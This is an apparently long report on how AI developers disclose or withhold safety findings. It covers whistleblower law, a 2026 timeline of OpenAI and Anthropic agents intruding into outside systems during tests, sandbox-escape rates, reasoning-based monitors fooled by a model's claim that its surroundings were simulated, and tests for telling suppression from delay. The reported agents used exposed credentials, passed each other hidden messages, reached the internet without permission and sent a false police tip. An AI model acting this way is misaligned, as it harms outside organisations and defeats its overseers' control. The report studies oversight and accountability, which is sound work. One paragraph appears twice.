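The law might protect an employee who knew that a developer had left a dangerous result in biology out of a system card, but probably not one who knew that it had left out a high rate of flattery or bad medical advice, because that harm would be unlikely to count as catastrophic. The law does not protect contractors or outside evaluators, although developers often use them for safety tests. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, but an employee can also sue for damages, and the law makes such a suit easier to win by shifting the burden of proof to the employer.

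The law protects employees who report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person in the company, but not those who give the same information to a newspaper. It may therefore help regulators learn about a withheld finding without the public ever hearing of it.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover reports of any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, whether or not it was illegal. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical rules, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to Sayidali and colleagues. They also describe how hard it can be to prove retaliation. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company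 said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies.

Since 2 August 2026, EU law has protected people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The protection covers contractors and suppliers as well as employees, though artificialintelligenceact.eu warns that some member states may be slow to implement it. Whistleblowers can send documents to the AI Office and answer its questions anonymously, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. But the protection applies only to people whose contracts fall under EU law, according to AIWI, a group that advises AI whistleblowers. Most employees of the leading American developers can therefore report anonymously but would have to rely on American law for protection if their employers found out.

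## The agent incidents of 2026: what came out, when and how

In a series of incidents in 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions against other organisations' computer systems. Most happened while the companies or an outside evaluator were testing the models. The public learned about the incidents from staff, victims, the evaluator and the developers. The European Commission later made enquiries. All dates in the table are from 2026.

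| Incident | When it happened | When the developer learned of it | When the public learned of it | Who told the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early warnings inside OpenAI | From 8 May | Some staff by about 26 May | Early August | Developer |
| Hugging Face intrusion | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Victim, then developer |
| Three intrusions during Anthropic's tests | From April | 24 July | 30 July | Developer |
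| A fourth intrusion during Anthropic's tests | January | August | 9 September | Developer |
| Attacks during a UK government test | July | By 4 August | 4 August; fuller accounts on 23 October | Evaluator |
| OpenAI agents' leak of users' images and actions against government sites | Unclear | Unclear | Late September | Developer, outside researchers and journalists |
| Tens of thousands of possible incidents at both companies | "Recent months" | Still investigating in September | 26 September | Journalist citing unnamed sources |
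| Claude's unintended actions on real websites | Unclear | Unclear | 9 October | Developer |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | More than two months later | 9 October | Victim, after the developer told it |

Where the dates are clear, most of the delay usually came before the developer knew what its model had done. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January intrusion, then disclosed it within six weeks. The early warnings at OpenAI are an exception, because some staff saw them about ten weeks before the public heard. Only the time after a developer learned of an incident can count as withholding, whether or not the delay was deliberate. But most of the dates in the third column come from the developers, who look better if they learned late and published quickly.

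### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that autonomous AI agents had broken into the company's systems. The company did not know which model powered them, but suggested it could be a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted one that anyone could download. Four days later, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still attributed the attack to an "AI agent framework".

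OpenAI did not recognise its own agents either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert two days later led it to investigate a test, and on 20 July it found Hugging Face login credentials among files its agents had saved. When OpenAI passed these on, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI (2026) announced its role the next day. Hugging Face had evidence of an attack and OpenAI had evidence that its agents had misbehaved, but the companies had to share this evidence to establish that both concerned the same event.

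The announcement was incomplete. On 28 July OpenAI added that its agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts in other tests. The programmer Simon Willison then used a video of OpenAI's talk at a security conference to assemble a timeline going back to May.

OpenAI's later technical report describes several missed warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the same kind of activity, but the people on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal server. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its hacking tests two days later. The leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet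 understand why the agents' messages mattered. OpenAI concedes that it could have responded earlier to some of these signals.

Reuters had already reported part of this. Smith's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face*, a security firm's blog post, relays a Reuters story that the intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July and that OpenAI made the connection several days later. OpenAI replied that the story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them. Its technical report later gave dates that matched both points. Reuters may have got other details wrong, but an unspecific denial is little reason to doubt a story's main facts.

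Outsiders could not have found this incident by reading system cards or re-testing released models, because the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. It would not have appeared in California's mandatory reports either, since state officials judged that it fell below the reporting threshold.

### Anthropic's searches

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began on 23 July and reviewed 141,006 test runs. By the next day, they had found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing contractor had left the connection open.

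Anthropic informed the contractor and contacted the victims on 27 July, then told the public three days later. Neither of the two organisations it had managed to reach had noticed anything. Anyone waiting for a victim to complain would have missed these incidents, which were discovered because of a rival's disclosure.

Anthropic urged other developers to carry out similar reviews, and outsiders could now ask them whether they had searched their own records. Outsiders could infer more from a developer's silence if it had confirmed a search, just as they can when they know a test was run.

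Anthropic's search had missed a set of tests. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering transcripts for METR to examine, and found a fourth intrusion, from January. So METR's review helped to uncover an incident before METR had reported anything. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of testing and training. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. On 9 September, Anthropic reported that the wider search had found the four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

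It is reassuring that the search was so large and that it found the known cases again. But Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and found that they would have missed the most serious incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. If the Claude model that reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts accepted such reasoning as readily, it could have missed similar cases.

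Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, because the models seemed to believe the real targets were part of the exercise. By September it thought the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way that justified carrying on. It said it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on what the model wrote. Anthropic announced this correction itself, but the public had only the milder account for six weeks.

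### The UK government's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing models' hacking abilities with internet access on and some safety filters off when, on 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI told the public a week later. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

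In August, the researchers were not yet sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI had found no resulting harm and searched about 40,000 earlier transcripts for similar behaviour.

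On 23 October AISI published a further investigation of why Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project, and Anthropic published its own assessment the same day, so readers could compare the two accounts. AISI had some reason to emphasise the model's conduct, because it had chosen to leave the internet connection on, while Anthropic had some reason to emphasise the test conditions.

Anthropic published its own assessment on the same day, so readers could compare it with AISI's. AISI had some reason to emphasise the model's conduct, because it had chosen to leave the internet connection on, while Anthropic had some reason to emphasise the test conditions.

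Outsiders would probably have missed this behaviour if they had re-tested the model, since most can use only the filtered Fable 5. The system card was no more useful, because Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks had not led it to expect misconduct this severe.

### OpenAI's September disclosures and the Axios report

In September, OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). OpenAI, outside researchers and newspapers reported more cases towards the end of the month. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) lists a leak of 53 images from ChatGPT users, a breach of an Australian government website, and attempts to hack other sites, including some US government ones.

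In its July update, OpenAI said it had found "a small number of cases" in which models used exposed credentials on other services. The later disclosures don't show that this statement was false, because it described only one kind of misconduct. But anyone who took it as a count of everything OpenAI's agents had done would have been badly misled.

Mills's main claim, published on 26 September, came from unnamed sources. They said that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, many of them not public, in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic.

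The figure combines very different events. Some came from activity like red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave so that the developer can learn how it fails. The figure also includes unsuccessful attempts to get past restrictions, and most of the incidents were not known to have caused harm. Mills gives no breakdown, so readers can't work out how many were successful, unprovoked actions against real organisations.

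The number is also not a count of withheld findings, since the companies were still investigating. It is compatible with Anthropic's statement of 9 September, because tens of thousands of milder incidents could exist without any as severe as the four intrusions. In its next disclosure, on 9 October, Anthropic described milder incidents that it had not previously published, which supports the general claim but not the number.

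### Turning rates into counts

If a company publishes the rate at which a model misbehaves in testing, outsiders can multiply it by the number of runs to estimate the unpublished number of incidents. Mills reports that Anthropic and other companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. A rate of 1.5% over 300,000 runs would mean 4,500 incidents, and a rate of 1% over two million runs would mean 20,000. A total in the tens of thousands is therefore not surprising for companies that test on this scale.

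This only works if the rate applies to all the runs. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gives a 1.5% rate of attempts to escape a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for testing. But Anthropic measured this on adversarial tasks that the model could not solve without escaping. Most ordinary tasks have a permitted solution, so the model has much less reason to try escaping.

Suppose that 2,000 of the 300,000 runs used these impossible tasks, and the model tried to escape in 1.5% of them but in only 0.01% of the rest. There would be about 30 attempts in each group, or 60 in total. Applying the 1.5% rate to every run would give 4,500, which is 75 times the actual number.

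Anthropic first found six runs with intrusions among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. It later searched 481 million transcripts, which would contain about 20,000 such runs at that rate, and reported seven. The rates probably differ mainly because the first search covered hacking tests in which the model might have been able to reach the internet, while most of the other transcripts came from different kinds of work. A transcript is not always a complete run, and the later search may have missed some cases, but neither is likely to explain most of the difference.

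An estimate based on the 1.5% rate could also be too low, because that rate covers one kind of misconduct by one model, while Mills's sources were counting many kinds by many models. To make a reliable estimate, outsiders would need the number of runs of each type, the rate for each, and a definition of what counted as an incident. A developer could publish all three without revealing the test questions.

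### The Philadelphia tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, described four kinds of misconduct, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites and getting round limits on access to data. Anthropic judged that the known cases had minimal real-world impact. Some involved US government websites, and the company had notified each agency and briefed the White House. It did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

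Philadelphia's police department said it was one of the organisations affected by Claude's actions. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, the model filled in a form on a police website, saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, according to Fortune. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified the department on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent the tip.

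*Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reported that the police were not told about the tip for months. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026), citing TechCrunch, says the company discovered the tip more than two months after the model sent it. If that second-hand account is right, Anthropic failed to notice the tip until after 18 September, then waited at most 19 days to tell the police. Someone who read only Landymore's article could easily conclude that Anthropic had known all that time.

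Anthropic had searched its records repeatedly in those two months, but mostly for other problems. For instance, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, its account from 31 August, describes monitors that looked for models escaping their test environments or exploiting faulty ones. Haiku could fill in a public form without escaping, so a search for escapes could easily have missed it.

The police had the tip in their website's records from the day it arrived, but they found it only after Anthropic told them to look.

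## Telling suppression from delay, disorganisation and legitimate secrecy

Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip 81 days after its model sent it, but may have known about the tip for only the last 19 of those days. Outsiders need to work out why a result is missing before they say what it means, so that they don't mistake a delay like this for a cover-up.

### Four explanations

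Suppose again that a company's model lied to its supervisors in 30 of 200 test scenarios, and the company left this out of its system card.

One explanation for a missing result is suppression, where someone decided not to publish it because it was bad. If so, good results from similar tests should still appear, and the company will struggle to give a reason for the omission that doesn't also apply to those results.

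A result may also be missing because the company plans to publish it but is still checking it or writing it up. If delay is the explanation, favourable results should be late too, and the missing one should eventually appear without anyone forcing the company to release it.

In a disorganised company, a result may go unpublished without anyone deciding to withhold it. The team that ran the test might never have sent the result to the people writing the model card. The omissions should then look haphazard, and some mistakes should make the company look worse than it is.

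Finally, the company may have a legitimate reason for secrecy, such as keeping attackers from learning about a weakness they could use. Even then, it should usually be able to publish a summary, or at least show the full result to an outside reviewer.

These explanations overlap, because people who are short of time tend to write up their successes first. Smyth, Kirkham and colleagues (2011), in *Frequency and reasons for outcome reporting bias in clinical trials*, interviewed 59 trialists about differences between their protocols and their articles. In 16 of the trials, the researchers had analysed a planned outcome but left it out of the article, and in 15 of those their reason depended on the result. Many of these trialists thought a finding of no difference was uninteresting or not worth journal space.

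Only one of the trialists described deliberate suppression. The trialist's team had found more harm among people who received the treatment, and worried about how health services would react. "So we buried it," the trialist said. Yet the team had already presented the finding at two scientific meetings, where colleagues told them it was probably due to chance.

Selective reporting was therefore common in this group, while deliberate concealment was rare. The interviews may understate concealment, since researchers with industry funding were less likely to take part. But they suggest that outsiders who can show that a company's omissions depended on the results still shouldn't assume that anyone meant to deceive.

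### Tests that separate them

| Test | Suppression | Delay | Disorganisation | Legitimate secrecy | Can outsiders apply it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the developer know, and since when? | Yes, for longer than checking would take | Yes, but only recently | Some staff knew, but not those writing the card | Yes | Seldom |
| Who decided? | Someone who had seen the result | Nobody decided against publishing | Nobody | Staff applying a standing rule | Almost never |
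| Do good results of the same kind also go missing? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often |
| Did the developer give its reason beforehand and apply it evenly? | No | It may have announced a date | It had no reason | Yes | Yes |
| Could it have published a summary? | Yes | Yes, after checking | Yes | Sometimes, and if so it did | Usually |
| Did the result appear once attention had passed? | No, or only when it no longer mattered | Yes, roughly as promised | Often soon after someone asked | Once the danger had passed | Yes, by waiting |

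Outsiders generally need records from staff, a reviewer or a court to find out when a company learned of a result or who decided to leave it out. They can try the other four tests with public documents, but each can mislead.

Developers may withhold good results for reasons that are not innocent. *On closed-door AI safety research* describes interviews in the self-driving car industry, where some people saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage to keep from rivals. An AI developer with the same attitude might hide its best safety methods even if it had no bad results to conceal. A company could also withhold a whole group of results because one was bad, since publishing the rest would make the missing one obvious.

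A company's stated reason for not publishing a result is most convincing if the company wrote it down before it had the result. Outsiders can then check whether the company acted the same way in another case where the reason applied. Waiting is the simplest way to test whether a result is only delayed, but outsiders need some idea of how long honest people take to publish.

### How often results are merely late

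Medicine offers the best figures on lateness. A US law passed in 2007 requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of collecting the last data on the primary outcome. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked every trial that they could identify as due by 16 September 2019:

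| Results | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported on time | 1,722 | 40.9% |
| Reported late | 964 | 22.9% |
| Not reported | 1,523 | 36.2% |
| Total | 4,209 | 100% |

Most sponsors missed the deadline, though in theory they could be fined more than $10,000 a day. Of the 2,487 trials that missed it, 39% had reported by the time of the count, and others had only recently become due.

*Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials for longer. Results were available for 58% of them within two years and for 81% within five. An outsider who listed the 454 trials without results at two years would have found results for 251 of them, or 55%, three years later.

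Researchers most often blame a lack of time for leaving studies unpublished. Song, Loke and Hooper (2014), in *Why Are Medical and Health-Related Studies Not Being Published?*, reviewed 54 surveys of people with unpublished studies. In the typical survey, lack of time or low priority accounted for 33% of the unpublished studies, unimportant or negative results for 12%, and problems with a sponsor or funder for 9%. These reasons are self-reported, and researchers can easily give a study low priority because its results were disappointing.

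Reporting also varies with an organisation's size and type. DeVito and colleagues found that the US government reported only 31% of its own trials on time, the lowest share of any type of sponsor. Disorganisation seems a more likely cause than a wish to hide so many results. After adjusting for other differences, the odds of reporting were 17 times as high for the sponsors with the most trials as for those with the fewest. Companies reported on time more often than universities and other non-industry sponsors, but their overdue trials were more likely to stay unreported.

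A missed deadline is therefore more suspicious at a large company with practised staff, such as the leading AI developers. The antidepressant trials, where nearly every missing result was bad, also belonged to drug companies. The medical percentages show that late results are often delayed rather than suppressed, but they don't carry over directly to system cards, because developers usually publish those within days or weeks of a release and nobody appears to have made a similar count.

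### Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. Two years earlier, it had promised the White House to publish reports on all significant new public models, including tests of dangerous abilities where it could responsibly disclose them. On 2 April, a spokesperson said Google had tested the model before release and that more documents were "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*).

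Google published the first edition of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April. In it, the company listed tests under its safety framework but gave no results, and promised a report on dangerous capabilities "coming soon". In *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, had suggested two explanations. Google might not have finished testing, or it might have a new policy of holding results back until the model's full release. Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate".

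By 9 May, Google's updated *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* included the results. The March model had not reached any of the framework's critical levels, but it had reached an early-warning threshold for helping with cyberattacks. The April card had not included this unfavourable finding.

It is unclear when Google learned of this. In April it wrote that it had run its evaluations, including the framework tests, "prior to release". Those words are missing from the passage in the May edition. Google also explains there that its tests of the older Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. It may therefore have run some of the dangerous-capability tests after the release, or it may have changed the wording only because the card now covered two versions of the model. If Google had the result on release day, the public waited about six weeks for it.

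The other tests mostly count against suppression. The April card left out all the framework results, though most were reassuring. The model had reached none of seven critical levels and only one early-warning threshold. Google itself then published the bad result within about three weeks of promising a report, while the model was still current enough for critics to care. Its longer technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), gave a worse result. A later version of the model had solved six of 12 hard hacking challenges, while the March version had solved four on what appears to be the same set.

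Legitimate secrecy is a poor explanation, because Google could have summarised the warning in one sentence and later did. Google's stated reason, that it would publish a full report once per model family after the final version came out, is only partly convincing. A footnote in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a list on its website, describes the earlier Gemini 2.0 Pro as "an experimental model only", so the company may have habitually treated experimental models differently. But the White House pledge covered public releases, and the published extracts contain no exception for previews. They also set no deadline, so it is hard to prove that a late card broke the promise.

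Delay is the most likely explanation for the missing cyber result, at perhaps 85%, and the chance that someone held it back because it was bad is nearer 10%. Google deserves less benefit of the doubt about who had tested the model. In April it did not answer when journalists asked whether the UK AI Security Institute had done so. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that 60 lawmakers made that accusation in August, partly over this, and that Google then confirmed the institute had tested Gemini 2.5. Answering yes or no requires no write-up, so delay can't explain more than four months of silence. An agreement with the institute might explain it, but Google is not reported to have mentioned one.

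### OpenAI's missing card for GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and announced that it would not publish a system card because the model was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better than GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

This argument makes some sense, but only for abilities. OpenAI published a card for those stronger models in the same week, and if a stronger model is not dangerously good at something, a weaker one from the same company probably isn't either. But a weaker model may be easier to trick into breaking its rules, or more likely to mislead its users. Kahn and Nolan also point out that OpenAI was advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose tests had shown some risks, though below the level that would have stopped its release.

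OpenAI had not applied its reason evenly. The original card for GPT-4.5, released that February, included the statement "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model", which OpenAI later removed, according to the Interconnects newsletter article *GPT-4.5*. OpenAI's full *GPT-4.5 system card* rated the model's risk as medium for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for persuasion, and low for cybersecurity and autonomy. In April, OpenAI used the same label for a model it released without a card. OpenAI might answer that GPT-4.5 deserved a card because it was the company's largest model to date. That would be a sensible rule, but readers would need to know it in advance to check whether OpenAI was following it.

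OpenAI most likely decided that a report on GPT-4.1 wasn't worth the trouble (about 90% confidence). None of the four explanations quite fits that decision, because they all assume there is a result to publish. No public evidence shows that OpenAI had a bad result for this model, and the chance that it was hiding a particular one is perhaps 5%. Critics can still object to the decision, and they could do so immediately because OpenAI announced it.

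### Three cases with inside evidence

For some of the other disputes, outsiders know more about what the company had and when. The percentages below are rough judgements, like those above.

| Missing information | Likeliest explanation | Confidence | Evidence that would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's contractor filter gap, up to its February 2026 report | Disorganisation | 95% | A message showing that the report's writers already knew |
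| The same gap, from April to August 2026 | Delay | 80% | A decision to postpone the news because it was embarrassing |
| Evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's November assessment | Legitimate secrecy | 75% | Another reviewer finding it much more alarming than METR's summary |
| Meta's Project Mercury | Suppression | 65% | Records of staff rejecting the method before they saw the results |

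The verdict on METR's evidence assumes that trade secrecy is legitimate, which some critics dispute. It also covers only the measurements, not the uncertainty that Anthropic left out of its August report. Project Mercury is the only case here where suppression seems more likely than not, because Meta could have published the result along with its objections to the method. Outsiders can't be much more confident than that while they have only the quotations that the plaintiffs' lawyers chose.

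### Who should have to explain a gap

Many critics think a developer should have to explain any gap, because only the developer knows the reason. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises*, written days after the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, argued that without a model card the public could not tell whether Google had run any safety tests. Google could easily have answered that question, while outsiders could have spent months on it and still been unsure. If companies can ignore such questions without consequence, they have less reason to keep good records or publish bad news.

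US law on clinical trials already works partly in this way. Sponsors are legally responsible for the accuracy of their registry entries, so a sponsor is in breach even if it appears to have missed its deadline only because it entered wrong data. DeVito and colleagues consider this a strength of the law, since sponsors could otherwise avoid scrutiny by keeping poor records.

One objection is that this rule punishes the companies that publish most. Suppose one developer publishes 200 statements that outsiders can check and another publishes 20, and each makes an honest mistake in one statement out of 50. Outsiders will find about four discrepancies at the more open company and probably none at the other. If every discrepancy leads to a public demand for an explanation, the company's lawyers will recommend shorter cards. Explaining a discrepancy can also reveal the secret the company was trying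 to protect.

This objection is a good reason for outsiders to change how they count gaps, but not to stop asking for explanations. If they check every developer against the same list of basic items, the company with the thinnest model card will have the most to explain. The British lawmakers asked Google for commitments that would suit such a list: a set timetable for safety reports, the names of outside testers, and a definition of deployment that begins when the public can use a model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF report*, a separate document on tests under its safety framework, suggests that companies can make this kind of reporting routine. If publishing an explanation would be dangerous, the company could give it privately to an evaluator.

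A duty to explain should also not require companies to prove their innocence. It is fair to criticise a company for leaving a gap unexplained, but its silence does not prove that it is hiding a bad result.

### How a false accusation arises

A critic can draw the wrong conclusion from accurate figures. In Google's April card, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of safety violations on questions about images was 4.2 percentage points lower than an older model's. In the May card, the improvement for the same March version was only 0.8 points, and the gain in following instructions safely had fallen from 12.6 points to 4.3. Google explained in the May card that it had changed the tests and that the figures were not comparable. The improvement on text questions had also risen, from 3.6 points to 7.0. Someone who noticed only the two declines might accuse Google of having exaggerated in April.

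More often, the supposedly missing document is public and the critic has failed to find it. *The mysterious case of the disappearing pilot study* could not find full articles for 267 of 484 studies presented at conferences on health behaviour. Of the 43 authors who replied to a follow-up email, eight had published a matching article. The search had missed six of these articles, and the other two came out after it ended. Authors with an article to show may have been keener to reply, so the true error rate could be lower than eight in 43.

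A critic can also mistake a real gap in disclosure for a breach of the law. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* counted 1,468 completed trials with no results in the US registry, but could identify only four that broke US law. The true number was probably much higher, because the tracking data did not yet reflect a February 2020 court ruling that extended the law to older trials. Even so, the evidence fell far short of showing that all 1,468 broke the law.

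### How to word a finding

Each stronger claim about a gap needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The card gives no result for this test | The card, any appendices and earlier cards it relies on |
| The company promised the result | The version of the promise in force at the time |
| The company has the result and hasn't published it | Confirmation that it ran the test and knows the outcome |
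| The result is unfavourable | The result, or a description by someone who has seen it |
| The company withheld it because it was unfavourable | A record of the decision, or a pattern with no good innocent explanation |

Critics usually go wrong by describing evidence for one row in the language of a lower one. Unlike "omitted", which only describes a document, "hid" and "buried" imply a motive. "Refused to say" is fair only if the company received the question and declined to answer it.

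DeVito and colleagues show how to handle doubtful cases. They left out 666 trials whose sponsors had official permission to report late, as well as trials where a confidential registry entry would have settled whether the law applied. If a date lacked a day, they assumed the latest possible deadline. These choices probably excluded some real breaches, but they made the remaining 2,487 much harder to dispute.

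By the same standard, a critic could have written in mid-May 2025: "Google's card of 16 April listed safety-framework tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro without giving results. By 9 May, Google had reported that the March version reached an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. Google has not said when it obtained this result. We asked on 12 May and will add any reply." The last sentence, whose question and date are invented, lets readers see how long the company has had to answer. If Google had then produced a test log from late April, the critic could have added it without retracting anything.
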